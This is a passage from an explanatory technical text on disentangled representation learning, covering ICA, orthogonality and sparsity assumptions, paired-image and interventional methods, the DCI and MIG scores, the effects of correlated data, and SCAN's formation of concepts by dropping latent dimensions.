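Independent component analysis (ICA) can often find that rotation. It first rescales the code so that every direction has the same variance. It then searches for the axes along which the codes look least Gaussian, because a mixture of independent variables is generally closer to a Gaussian than the variables themselves. For two uniform factors, this turns the diamond back into a square. ICA cannot recover two Gaussian factors, because their mixtures are Gaussian too.

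Nelson and colleagues prove that an ordinary autoencoder followed by ICA approximately recovers the true factors, apart from their order and signs, under these assumptions:

- The factors are independent and not Gaussian.
- The process that turns factors into images is smooth and invertible.
- Neither that process nor the decoder stretches or shrinks small distances by more than a limited factor.
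- The autoencoder reconstructs the images perfectly.

The limit on stretching excludes the codes in the impossibility theorem. In the example with two uniform colours, when the object's colour is fixed at 0, a small change in the wall's colour moves the mixed code about 3.9 times as far near 0.98 as it does near 0. A decoder that roughly preserves distances cannot use such a code, so only rotations remain, which ICA can undo.

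The assumption is reasonable for some features. When a white square moves across a black background, each small step turns the same number of pixels white at one edge and black at the other, so equal steps change the image equally. This is no longer exactly true if the square also varies in size, but the theorem still applies, with a larger error, if the sizes are bounded. The theorem does not cover factors such as object identity, which cannot change in small steps.

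Nelson and colleagues tested the method on four sets of images, including photographs of a robot arm, using a plain autoencoder with no KL penalty. ICA raised its average modularity from 0.39 to 0.65, where 1 means that each dimension encodes a single factor. A beta-VAE averaged 0.59, but the two methods were almost equal on the robot images. The average compactness of the code was 0.40 after ICA, against 0.55 for the beta-VAE, so each factor was spread over more dimensions. Dropping a factor from the ICA code would often mean finding and removing several dimensions. All these scores are best cases, because the researchers used labels to choose the training settings.

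In larger pretrained models, ICA only partly removed the disagreement between runs. When Nelson and colleagues compared pairs of separately trained language, image and microscopy models, ICA removed between 25% and 59% of the disagreement that the best possible rotation could remove.

They also applied ICA to a large model of cell images, aiming to detect the effects of altering a gene while ignoring differences between batches of the experiment. Their classifier used decision trees, which consider one feature at a time. For experiments on the gene MTOR, it scored 0.690 on unseen batches when the code had only been rescaled, 0.705 after ICA and 0.679 after a random rotation (0.5 is chance). The three codes contained the same information, so these small differences came from the choice of axes.

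### Orthogonal effects on the image

Real features are often correlated, which makes independence an awkward requirement. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, instead define factors by how they change the image. Small changes in two different factors must alter the image in orthogonal directions, a property that a diagonal posterior encourages in a decoder. They also require that changing several factors together reveals no structure that is absent when each changes alone, and they assume that the process generating the images is smooth and invertible.

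Even then, orthogonal effects do not determine the factors. We can describe the position of a ball on a field by its horizontal and vertical coordinates, or by its distance and angle from the centre. Both descriptions have orthogonal effects, because moving the ball outwards is always perpendicular to moving it around the centre. Simon and colleagues prove that either of two additional assumptions is enough to settle the choice:

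- The factors are independent, and at most one of them is Gaussian.
- Every combination of values is possible, even if some combinations are rare.

On a rectangular field, the ball can have any horizontal position with any vertical position, but it can reach its greatest distance from the centre only at the corners. The assumption about combinations therefore favours horizontal and vertical coordinates. On a circular field, a ball at the far left can't also be at the top, so the assumption would favour distance and angle. Which features count as the true factors thus depends partly on the range of the data.

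Allowing correlation is an advance over ICA. Simon and colleagues give the example of altitude and temperature, which are correlated in nature but can still occur in any combination, as in a heated room on a mountain. Their result is an exception to the claim that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible, not a refutation of it, although they present it as a challenge. The impossibility theorem allows any generative process, including those in which the factors' effects overlap. Their result does not cover overlapping effects, such as those of the lamp and the wall paint discussed earlier, which both change the wall's pixels.

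To test the theory, Simon and colleagues trained 720 normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that convert data into a simple distribution. They built the simulated data to meet the theory's assumptions. Ordinary flows fitted the data well but consistently failed to recover the factors. Flows with a penalty on non-orthogonal effects often recovered them almost perfectly, and did about as well with dependent factors as with independent ones.

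An ordinary flow, like a VAE, has a Gaussian prior that favours independent dimensions, so the flow's failure suggests that favouring independence is not enough to recover the true factors. Simon and colleagues then removed the diagonal posterior from a beta-VAE. Its average disentanglement score fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from 0.53 to 0.18 on 3D Shapes, a dataset of rendered rooms.

In *From Core to Detail*, Galperin and Köthe (2026) use an orthogonality penalty to train a flow on small photographs of celebrities. The true factors of such photographs are unknown, so they aim only for statistical identifiability. They count a feature as stable if its effects on the image largely match those of a feature in another training run. The penalised flow had 121 stable features after 300 passes through the data and 154 after 500. Tuned VAEs had at most 16, and a flow without the penalty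 had none. The comparison favours the flow somewhat, because it had 2,352 dimensions and the VAEs had 32. About half of the best VAE's dimensions were stable, compared with roughly 5% of the penalised flow's after 300 passes.

Galperin and Köthe's results also show that stable features can be far from the true factors. The penalty that gave the most stable features on photographs scored only 0.07 for disentanglement on dSprites, where the factors are known, compared with 0.25 for beta-TCVAE. On 3D Shapes, the penalty scored higher, at 0.52 compared with 0.42 for beta-TCVAE. Galperin and Köthe also warn that their flows do not yet handle data with several disconnected classes.

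### Sparsity

Another way to choose the axes is to prefer dimensions that affect few pixels. Suppose the wall in the toy room covers 2,000 pixels and the object covers 500. If each colour has its own dimension, one dimension affects 2,000 pixels and the other affects 500. If both dimensions mix the colours, each affects all 2,500. The preference would therefore select the separate colours. In *Beyond ICA*, Wu (2026) lists this kind of structural sparsity among the assumptions that can make factors recoverable without labels when the decoder is smooth.

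Sparsity fails to separate two factors when one affects everything the other does. For example, a lamp that lights the whole room changes every pixel, while the wall's paint color changes only the pixels on the wall. A dimension that changed both the lamp and the paint color would affect no more pixels than one that changed the lamp alone, so sparsity gives no reason to separate them.

A method may also find sparse features without a sparsity penalty. Galperin and Köthe trained flows without one, and the most local feature affected about 3% of the pixels. When they shuffled the pixels of every photograph in the same way, separating pixels that had been neighbours, the flows found the same features, such as eye gaze and glasses. The sparsity therefore came from the data and the orthogonality penalty, not from a network designed to process small regions.

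Sparse autoencoders apply a different form of sparsity to large language models, describing each internal state of the model with a few active features from a dictionary of many thousands. Deleting one of these features does not reliably delete one piece of information. *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) found that setting biology features to zero was ineffective, and that removing knowledge required pushing them to negative values. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask and colleagues, 2025) found that features could be broken down into smaller ones. A feature for Einstein split into parts that included "scientist" and "Germany", so deleting it would remove several things at once. Features also vary between training runs. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*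 (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that large dictionaries trained on the same model from different random starting points shared only about 30% of their features.

### Pairs of images

All the methods so far treat each image as a separate observation. An agent that watches the world change has more information, because most of a scene stays the same from one moment to the next. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) consider pairs of images that share some factors but not all. For example, two nearby frames of a video may show a robot arm with some of its joints moved and the others still.

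They prove that a learner can recover every factor, apart from their order and scale, if it knows how many factors change in each pair, even if it doesn't know which ones. The theorem assumes unlimited data, independent and continuous factors, and a smooth and invertible process that generates the images. The pairs must also vary enough that each factor has some chance of being the only one that stays fixed in both of two randomly chosen pairs. In the toy room, this means that at least two factors must change in each pair. If only one changed, each pair would keep three of the four factors fixed, so any two pairs would have at least two fixed factors in common.

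The practical method modifies a beta-VAE and estimates how many factors changed between the two images. For each latent dimension, it measures the KL divergence between the two images' posteriors. It treats a dimension as shared if its divergence is below the midpoint between the largest and smallest values. It then replaces the two posteriors in each shared dimension with their average before decoding both images.

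Images A and B of the toy room, which formed the earlier example of a meet, show how this works. If every posterior has a standard deviation of 0.2, the largest divergence is 36.1 and the cutoff is about 18.1:

| Latent dimension | Image A | Image B | KL divergence | Treated as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | Shared |
| Object colour | −1.20 | −1.15 | 0.03 | Shared |
| Floor colour | 0.40 | −1.30 | 36.1 | Changed |
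| Wall colour | 1.50 | 0.20 | 21.1 | Changed |

Now suppose the code mixes object colour and wall colour into p and q. Their divergences are 9.8 and 11.4, so the method treats both as shared and averages them. The decoder then draws both walls in the same intermediate colour, 0.85. Both reconstructions are wrong, and the error pushes training away from the mixed code.

The procedure closely resembles Clark and colleagues' meet, but it happens during training, so the comparison helps create the separable dimensions that a meet requires.

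If the two walls had differed by 1.1 instead of 1.3, the divergence would have been 15.1, which is below the cutoff, and the method would have wrongly treated a repainted wall as unchanged. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that their practical method departs from the theory in several ways but report that it worked reliably on several datasets.

Other forms of partial information can also work. In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) analyse when labels for some factors, pairs that match on a known factor, or pairs ranked by one factor are enough. This requires knowing which factor each label or pair concerns, whereas Locatello and colleagues' pairs need no annotation.

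### Time, class and unlabelled groups

Side information such as the time or class of an image can fix the axes without describing any factor. Suppose object colour and wall colour are independent Gaussians with a variance of 1 in pictures taken in the morning. In the evening, the variance of object colour rises to 4. The mixed dimensions p and q are independent in the morning but have a correlation of 0.6 in the evening. If we require the dimensions to be independent at both times, we can rule out this mixture.

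Two groups are enough to rule out rotations in this example, but warped codes are harder to exclude. Wu describes two methods that use observed groups. Time-contrastive learning groups data by time segment, while the identifiable variational autoencoder groups it by other observed labels. Both methods need more than 2d groups for d Gaussian factors. The toy room has four factors, so it would need at least nine groups, each with a suitably different distribution of colours and objects.

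Wu proves that a learner can sometimes manage without the labels. The theory assumes that the factors follow a mixture of several Gaussians, one for each hidden group, and that the decoder applies a different linear rule, plus a constant, in each of several regions of the code. Networks with the common ReLU activation have this form. Three further conditions remove the ambiguity:

- No linear change of coordinates, with or without a shift, maps the mixture of Gaussians onto itself.
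- Each of the decoder's rules starts or stops applying at some boundary that is visible in the data, where no other rule changes.
- No two combinations of a group and a rule produce the same Gaussian in the data.

Unusually, this result does not require the decoder to be continuous or invertible. But these conditions alone recover the factors only up to a linear transformation and a shift, which may still mix wall colour with object colour. To separate individual factors, Wu also assumes that the factors are independent within each group. The theory assumes that each observation has as many numbers as there are factors, so it does not directly cover an image with 4,096 pixels and four factors. It also does not cover a standard beta-VAE, whose prior is a single Gaussian that stays the same under any rotation.

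### Interventions

An intervention changes how one or more factors vary and leaves the rest of the process unchanged. For example, someone might repaint the walls of many rooms in colours from a new range. Unlike the paired images, these pictures need not show the same room before and after the change.

In *Intervening to Learn and Compose Causally Disentangled Representations*, Markham, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) assume that each concept is a linear function of a network's code plus Gaussian noise, and that the functions for different concepts do not duplicate one another. They also assume that the decoder is differentiable and maps different codes to different images. Under these assumptions, they prove that intervening on each concept, one at a time, determines both the functions and the joint distribution of the concepts.

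They built a module based on this theory and added it to existing VAEs. In a simulated world of shapes, they measured the distance between generated images and real ones that the model had not seen. For images with one altered concept, the distance was 0.063, compared with 0.166 for a VAE trained on the same images without information about which intervention produced each one. For images with two altered concepts, a combination missing from training, the distances were 0.081 and 0.248, so this information clearly helped. Locatello and colleagues' method for pairs scored 0.335 and 0.355, but it also reconstructed images much less accurately, so these scores don't isolate how well it separated the concepts.

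Interventions on exactly one factor can be hard to arrange outside a simulation. Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, observe that guarantees of recovering single factors in the general non-linear case rely on demanding assumptions. Each intervention must target one factor and cut it off from its usual causes, and interventions on the same factor must come in matched pairs with sufficiently different effects. The samples must also be independent, and the learner must know the number of factors in advance.

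Acartürk and colleagues relax the conditions on the interventions, which may now affect several unknown factors at once and leave their usual causes in place. They still require that the set of affected factors include all of its members' direct causes, and that the interventions together change the distribution in as many different directions as there are factors in the set. The learner can then recover the set as a block, free of information about anything else, but cannot necessarily separate the factors within it. If the interventions move several joints of a robot arm together, the block might contain the angles of all those joints and exclude the lighting. A system could drop the whole block, as Clark and colleagues allow, but it could not drop the elbow's angle and keep the wrist's.

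## Whether trained models separate features

The theory does not guarantee that a particular beta-VAE, trained on a particular set of images, will separate the true factors, so researchers train networks and examine their codes. They usually use synthetic images because they know the value of every factor in each image and can compare these values with the codes.

### Scores for separation

*A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) proposed three scores, now known as DCI, to replace visual inspection, which was still the standard method. For each factor, the researcher trains a predictor to estimate the factor's value from the code and records how important each latent dimension is to the estimate.

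1. Disentanglement is high if each dimension is important for only one factor.
2. Completeness is high if each factor depends on only one dimension.
3. Informativeness measures how accurate the estimates are.

Disentanglement and completeness correspond to what Higgins and colleagues call modularity and compactness. To calculate the disentanglement of dimension j when there are K factors, let Pᵢⱼ be the share of the dimension's total importance that goes to factor i. Then:

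Dⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ

The result is 1 if the dimension matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all K. The overall score is an average weighted by each dimension's importance. Completeness applies the same formula to each factor's shares across the dimensions.

Chen and colleagues proposed the mutual information gap (MIG), which needs no predictor. For each factor v, let I₁ be the information about v in the dimension that carries the most, and I₂ the information in the runner-up. The gap is the difference as a share of the factor's entropy, H(v):

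gap = (I₁ − I₂) / H(v)

The MIG is the average gap over all factors. It is low if a rotation has spread a factor over several dimensions or if a second dimension duplicates the first.

Suppose a simplified room contains an object and a wall, each either red or blue, and all four combinations are equally common. Each colour then has an entropy of 1 bit. The table shows scores for five possible codes, assuming the predictors rely equally on equally useful dimensions.

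| Code | MIG | Disentanglement | Completeness | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dimension per colour | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Mixed dimensions p and q | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Both colours in one dimension | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Object colour in two dimensions, wall colour in a third | 0.5 | 1 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Object colour only | 0.5 | 1 | 1 (object only) | 75% |

In the mixed code, let red be 1 and blue be −1. When the two colours differ, p is zero whichever one is red, so p carries half a bit about each colour. Likewise, q is zero whenever the colours match, so it also carries half a bit about each. Every gap is therefore zero.

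The third code has a perfect MIG, but dropping its only active dimension would remove both colours. *FAVAE* (2019), which applies a similar method to sequences, found that a large beta can in practice gather all the factors into one dimension and so produce a high MIG. In the fourth code, a system can drop the object's colour by removing two dimensions together, despite the low MIG.

Disentanglement is the most relevant score for dropping features, because it measures whether removing a dimension would also lose information about other factors. It has to be read together with informativeness, because the last code in the table has a perfect disentanglement score even though it has lost the wall's colour. Completeness affects how many dimensions the system must find and remove to drop a factor.

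None of these scores measures whether similar values have similar codes. A dimension that stored 16 wall colours in a scrambled order could still score perfectly, but a meet of two nearly identical reds might drop the wall's colour.

Trained networks can also rank differently on different scores. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) compared two networks trained on 3D Shapes whose traversals looked about equally disentangled. One had a MIG of 0.66 and a DCI disentanglement of 0.77, while the other had 0.33 and 0.94. The second is probably better for dropping features, even though its MIG is half as high.

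Locatello and colleagues recommend the DCI formula but found that the result also depends on how one measures the relation between dimensions and factors. In one network, object colour and size seemed to be the more entangled factors when measured with importance weights from decision trees, but viewing angle and wall colour seemed more entangled when measured with mutual information.

### Early results on simple shapes

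Higgins and colleagues introduced an earlier score in the 2017 paper that named the beta-VAE. They pick a factor, such as scale, and generate pairs of images that share its value but differ at random in everything else. They encode both images, take the absolute difference in each latent dimension and average it over many pairs. A linear classifier then predicts the shared factor from these averages, and its accuracy is the score. If scale is the shared factor and has its own dimension, the average difference in that dimension is close to zero, which makes scale easy to identify.

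On the images of hearts, ovals and squares, a beta-VAE with beta set to 4 scored 99.2%, compared with 61.6% for an ordinary VAE, in which all but one dimension encoded at least two factors. InfoGAN, which also learns without labels, scored 73.5%, and DC-IGN, which uses some labels, scored 99.3%.

However, a score of 99% does not mean that a system could drop any given feature. The score covers horizontal position, vertical position, scale and rotation, but not shape, which the beta-VAE had no dimension for. As Chen and colleagues point out, the score also does not measure whether each factor has only one dimension, so the beta-VAE lost no points for splitting rotation over two. Principal component analysis scored 84.9%, well above the ordinary VAE, although Higgins and colleagues note that its components do not generally align with the factors.

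The rotation dimensions also followed each shape's symmetry. During a full turn, they went through one cycle for the heart, two for the oval and four for the square. They therefore recorded how far each shape was through its own cycle, so a system that drops shape cannot determine the angle from them.

Results may have varied between runs in the 2016 experiments on the same images. Higgins and colleagues trained ten copies of each network from different random starting points, scored each three times, and discarded the lower half of the thirty scores. They also found that disentanglement fell when they kept fewer values of each factor, so that neighbouring images differed more. The original dataset suited the method because its designers had chosen very small steps between values.

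For photographs of celebrities, the evidence in the 2017 paper consists of traversals. Some dimensions changed one feature, such as head direction or hairstyle. Another dimension turned an elderly man into a younger woman. Higgins and colleagues list this as a factor the network discovered, but a system with only this dimension could not drop age and keep gender.

### The large comparison of 2019

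Each new method arrived with experiments in which it outperformed its predecessors. To compare the methods on equal terms, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 networks for the paper that also contains the impossibility theorem. They tested six methods:

- beta-VAE
- Burgess and colleagues' schedule of rising capacity
- FactorVAE
- beta-TCVAE
- two versions of DIP-VAE

They tried six penalty strengths for each method and trained 50 networks at each strength, using different random seeds, which determine chance elements of training such as the starting weights. All the networks had the same architecture and ten latent dimensions. They used seven datasets (dSprites, three harder variants of it, and images of cars, toys and rendered rooms) and measured the results with six scores, including the MIG and DCI disentanglement.

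No method was consistently the best. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in scores within a dataset. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. A lucky run with a poor setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one. These percentages depend on the settings that Locatello and colleagues tested, and a different range of penalties might have changed them.

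The result is consistent with the early successes. It suggests that a beta-VAE can separate the factors of simple images, but does not do so reliably.

An unreliable method would still be useful if people could train many networks and recognise the best one. With labels, they can calculate a disentanglement score for each network. Locatello and colleagues tested whether reconstruction error, the KL divergence, the full VAE objective or the total correlation of the codes could replace that score when there are no labels, but none correlated with it consistently across datasets.

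"Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" also tested choosing the method and penalty strength on a dataset with labels and reusing them elsewhere. When only the random seed changed, the chosen setting did at least as well as a random one in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9%, barely better than chance, when the score was different too. Even a good setting does not tell us which of the 50 networks trained with it scored well.

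The penalties on dependence mostly apply to random codes drawn from the posterior, but researchers usually use the posterior's mean as an image's code. Locatello and colleagues also found that as they raised the penalty, the total correlation of the random codes generally fell, while that of the means generally rose. The main exception was the version of DIP-VAE that directly penalises correlations between the means.

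Noise can produce this pattern. Suppose the means in two dimensions each have a variance of 0.2 across images, with a correlation of 0.9 between them, and the encoder adds independent noise with a variance of 0.8 to each. The random codes then have a correlation of only 0.18. Their total correlation is about 0.02 nats, compared with 0.83 nats for the means, so the penalty is almost satisfied even though the means are strongly correlated.

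This correlation suggests that dropping dimensions may fail, but does not prove it. Dimensions that encode separate factors can have correlated means if the factors themselves are correlated. The factors in these datasets varied independently, though, so strongly correlated means suggest that some dimensions share a factor. Inactive dimensions may account for part of the effect. Their means barely change from image to image, but total correlation does not depend on scale, so even tiny changes count if they are correlated.

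In 2020 Locatello and colleagues extended the study to more than 14,000 networks and added MPI3D, a set of robot-arm images. The choice of method still explained 37% of the variation, and choosing a good network without labels remained unsolved. These negative findings concern methods that learn from single, unlabelled images. Training on pairs of images separates factors much more reliably, even when the factors are correlated.

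### Correlated training data

In an early example of features that vary together, Higgins and colleagues (2016) trained a network on images of an "amoeba" with four arms, coupled in pairs so that the length of one arm determined the length of its partner. The network used one dimension for each pair and a third to switch between two halves of one pair's range. They had hoped for this result, because the network had discovered the two quantities that actually varied. But no dimension represented a single arm, so a system could not drop the length of one arm and keep that of its partner.

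*On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* examines weaker correlations on a much larger scale, with 4,260 networks. The researchers took datasets with independent factors and sampled them unevenly, so that two factors, c₁ and c₂, became correlated:

p(c₁, c₂) ∝ exp(−(c₁ − αc₂)² / 2σ²)

The constant α puts the two factors on the same scale, and a smaller σ means a stronger correlation. The researchers then trained the same six methods as Locatello and colleagues and measured how hard the two factors were to separate in the code, with a higher score meaning more entanglement.

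| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Typical other pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object size and viewing angle (3D Shapes) | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08–0.09 |
| Orientation and horizontal position (dSprites) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Two movements of a robot arm (MPI3D) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15–0.16 |

Stronger correlation led to more entanglement on all three datasets, but the effect was large only on 3D Shapes. On the other two, the methods separated the factors less well to begin with, so stronger correlation had less separation to remove.

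In networks trained on strongly correlated data, one dimension typically followed the main trend, in which size and viewing angle rose together, and another captured departures from it. Of the 180 networks trained on the most strongly correlated version of 3D Shapes, even the one with the best DCI score mixed the two factors in this way. An average over all the factors can therefore be high even when one pair is badly entangled.

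The paper also proves that when factors are correlated, a disentangled model with an independent prior can't assign the data the highest possible probability, whereas an entangled model can. For example, a model with separate dimensions for height and foot size generates too many tall people with small feet. In the impossibility theorem, by contrast, the disentangled and entangled models assign the data equal probability. A VAE maximises this probability only approximately, so other tendencies of the method could still outweigh the bias towards entanglement.

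A high beta can make correlated features harder to separate. The scaled sum of height and foot size has a variance of 1.8, and their scaled difference has a variance of 0.2. Suppose the model is linear, the two features have equal and orthogonal effects on the image, and the decoder noise has a variance of 0.1. Under the survival rule, both the sum and the difference survive when beta is 1. When beta is 4, the threshold rises to 0.4 and only the sum survives. If height and foot size were uncorrelated, each would have a variance of 1 and both would survive.

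The network is then left with a single "size" dimension, s = (height + foot size)/√2, which misleads a meet in two ways:

| | Height | Foot size | s | Result of the meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 0.5 and 1.5 | 1 and 1 | 1.06 and 1.77 | Drops s and loses the shared foot size |
| Second pair | 0.5 and 1.5 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 1.41 and 1.41 | Keeps s, although neither feature is shared |

Dropping s from a concept removes both height and foot size, while a concept that keeps s specifies only their sum. If the code also has their difference as a second dimension, it still contains both features, but a system has to combine the two dimensions to recover either one.

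A few labels can be enough to find the right combination of dimensions. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* identifies the two entangled dimensions in a trained network and uses linear regression to replace them with estimates of the true factors. With 100 labelled images, the entanglement score for size and viewing angle fell from 0.38 to 0.17 at the strongest correlation, and from 0.26 to 0.10 at the middle one. A linear correction can fail if the entanglement involves more than two dimensions, or if a factor, such as object colour, has no natural order.

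Training on pairs of images worked better still. When the two images in each pair differed in one factor, Locatello and colleagues' method for pairs often achieved a perfect DCI disentanglement score, regardless of how strong the correlation was. Both remedies need information that a standard beta-VAE does not have.

### Allowing for correlation without labels

*Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* still uses unlabelled single images, but its penalty requires only that every combination of the dimensions' values be possible, not that the dimensions be independent. Simon and colleagues use a similar assumption to recover correlated factors.

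The penalty, known as HFS, works on two dimensions at a time. For each batch of images, the program forms every combination of the values that occur in the two dimensions. It finds the combination furthest from its nearest actual code and penalises that distance. If a batch contained only the codes (0, 0) and (1, 1), the missing combinations (0, 1) and (1, 0) would each be a distance of 1 from the nearest code. A single image with a code near each missing combination would remove most of the penalty, so the two dimensions can be strongly correlated as long as there are some exceptions.

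This can also help choose the axes. When a rotation turns a square of codes into a diamond, the corners of the surrounding square are empty, so rotating the codes back lowers the penalty, whether or not the factors are correlated.

The table gives the median DCI disentanglement of tuned networks, first for beta-VAE alone and then for beta-VAE with the new penalty.

| Correlation in the training data | 3D Shapes | dSprites | MPI3D |
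|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.707 → 0.912 | 0.322 → 0.499 | 0.256 → 0.328 |
| One pair of factors | 0.716 → 0.809 | 0.095 → 0.197 | 0.205 → 0.284 |
| Two pairs | 0.556 → 0.676 | 0.075 → 0.173 | 0.236 → 0.280 |
| One factor correlated with all the others | 0.380 → 0.635 | 0.114 → 0.158 | 0.118 → 0.161 |

The new penalty improved scores in every case, including when the factors were independent, but only the scores on 3D Shapes were high enough to make dropping single dimensions fairly safe. On dSprites, correlating one pair of factors cut the beta-VAE's score by more than two-thirds, and the new penalty restored less than half of the loss. Chance also still affected the scores. For the best result in the table, 0.912, the middle half of the networks ranged from 0.758 to a perfect 1.

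When the combined method was tuned on MPI3D, the best value of beta was zero, so the best networks for these robot images had no KL penalty, only the reconstruction term and the new penalty. This is some evidence against the claim that the KL penalty is what separates features, at least on images more complex than simple shapes.

### Flaws in the scores

Most of this evidence relies on the DCI disentanglement metric. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) tested this metric and several others on artificial codes instead of trained networks. The researchers knew exactly how each code related to the factors, so any wrong score had to come from the metric itself. Every metric they tested failed in at least one common situation.

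A code that had lost nine of ten factors could still get a perfect DCI disentanglement score. Raising beta can remove factors from a beta-VAE's code, so a network might score well partly because it has fewer factors left to mix. Its score would then overstate how many features a system could keep or drop.

Correlated factors cause the opposite error. If height and foot size are correlated, a predictor can use the height dimension to improve its estimate of foot size. The height dimension then appears to encode both, and the score falls even if each factor has its own dimension. This error does not explain the low scores in the table above, because the researchers trained those networks on correlated images but tested them on uncorrelated ones.

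By contrast, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), a popular score in research on identifiability, can overstate how well a code separates features. It matches each factor with one latent dimension and averages the correlations between them. Suppose a code consists of h + ½f and f + ½h, where h is height and f is foot size. If the factors are independent and have equal variance, the MCC is 0.89. If the correlation between them is 0.8, the MCC rises to 0.98, although the code mixes them just as much. Dropping the second dimension would still leave foot size in the first. Joshi and colleagues found scores as high as 0.97 for entangled codes.

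Small test sets can also inflate the scores. Joshi and colleagues show that the MCC for a code of m random numbers unrelated to the factors scales roughly as √(2 ln m / n), where n is the number of test images. With ten dimensions, that is about 0.02 for 10,000 images but 0.21 for 100. A researcher with few labels could therefore mistake noise for a weak sign of separation.

They also question whether a dataset always has a single correct list of factors. In an electrical circuit, the voltage across a resistor equals the current times the resistance. A code that stores only current and resistance loses no information, but the usual scores penalise it for omitting voltage just as they would penalise a real loss. For concepts, this means that these features cannot be fully separated, because a description that drops the voltage but keeps precise values for current and resistance still determines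 the voltage.

Only R², which measures how well a linear formula can predict the factors from the code, remained reliable with correlated factors, surplus dimensions and small samples. But R² can't distinguish a code with one dimension per factor from one whose dimensions are linear mixtures of all the factors, so it doesn't show whether a system can drop single dimensions. It is probably safest to report several scores along with the full table of which dimensions carry which factors.

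### Judging networks without known factors

All these scores require the true factors, which real datasets rarely include. Lang and colleagues (2026) propose an index that needs only the trained network and its data. It uses their repeated traversals to summarise how far different dimensions affect different features of the output. On their test data, the index agreed well with scores based on known factors. A reliable index of this kind could help people choose among training runs without labels, filling the gap that Locatello and colleagues identified.

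The index measures separation between output features, which is not always the same as separation between factors. A code with separate dimensions for lamp brightness and wall paint might score poorly because both factors change the wall's pixels, even though a system could drop either dimension.

Lang and colleagues' method must also account for differences between runs, which they say some earlier work ignored by reporting a single run. Two networks may store the same features in a different order, so Lang and colleagues train several networks, match their dimensions and combine the results.

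Their combined model, bfVAE, includes a target for the KL divergence and a penalty on total correlation. Across seven datasets of images and tables, it generally balanced separation and reconstruction better than the five VAEs they compared it with. They also warn that settings suited to images may not suit tables of measurements. Neighbouring pixels repeat much of their information, so an image can survive heavy compression. The columns of a table often share less information, so a large beta can discard features that a concept would need.

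## Experiments that form concepts by dropping dimensions

SCAN tests whether a system can form concepts from a code, whereas disentanglement scores only measure how the code stores its factors. In SCAN, a beta-VAE finds the latent dimensions without labels, and another network then learns from labelled pictures which dimensions each concept should keep. Later systems use labels to assign the dimensions in advance, and for some of these systems, researchers also measured how much of a feature remains in the code after its dimension is dropped.

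### How SCAN learns which dimensions to drop

To train SCAN, Higgins and colleagues first train a beta-VAE with 32 latent dimensions to encode pictures of a room. They then freeze this network and train a second VAE on descriptions of the pictures. The second VAE takes a list of attributes, such as "white suitcase, blue wall", and its encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each of the same 32 dimensions. These Gaussians represent the concept.

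Let x be a picture with code z, and let y be its description, with concept code v. The second stage maximises:

E[log p(y|v)] − β · KL(q(v|y) ‖ p(v)) − λ · KL(q(z|x) ‖ q(v|y))

The terms before λ are the usual beta-VAE objective, applied to descriptions instead of pictures. The last term ties the concept to the pictures it describes. KL divergence is not symmetric, so the order of the distributions in this term matters.

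Suppose two pictures share the description "red wall". Their object colours have means of −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. The table compares two possible distributions for the concept's object colour, both centred on 0.

| Concept's distribution | Forward: KL(picture ‖ concept) | Reverse: KL(concept ‖ picture) |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow (standard deviation 0.2) | 12.5 nats | 12.5 nats |
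| Wide (standard deviation 1.02) | 1.6 nats | 23.4 nats |

The forward divergence is large when the concept gives low probability to codes that its pictures have, so it favours a distribution wide enough to cover all those codes. The reverse divergence is large when the concept gives high probability to codes that a particular picture does not have, so it favours a narrow distribution however much the pictures vary.

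With the forward term alone, the best variance for a dimension is the variance of the pictures' means plus the average variance of their posteriors. Wall colour is nearly the same in every picture of a red wall, so the concept's standard deviation for wall colour stays at about 0.2. If the means for object colour have a variance of 0.96, the best variance is 0.96 + 0.04 = 1, which matches the prior. The concept then drops object colour, although no label marked it as irrelevant.

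The appendix to Higgins and colleagues' paper sets λ to 10 and β to 1. The main text swaps these values, which contradicts its advice to weight the forward term more heavily.

### Learning from ten pictures

The pictures came from DeepMind Lab, a simulated 3D environment. The wall, the floor and the object each had one of 16 colours, and the object was a hat, an ice lolly or a suitcase. The camera angle and the object's rotation also varied, but no description mentioned them. Higgins and colleagues picked 133 of 18,883 possible concepts at random, each specifying one to four factors, and trained SCAN on ten pictures of each concept. They then tested it on 50 new descriptions.

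They also followed one concept, "cyan wall", as SCAN learned it from fifteen pictures in three increasingly varied sets of five. After the first set, the concept specified six of the 32 dimensions, so it included features that those rooms happened to share. It specified four after the second set and two after the third, and those two encoded the wall's hue and brightness. A meet similarly loses a dimension whenever a new example differs from the earlier ones on that dimension.

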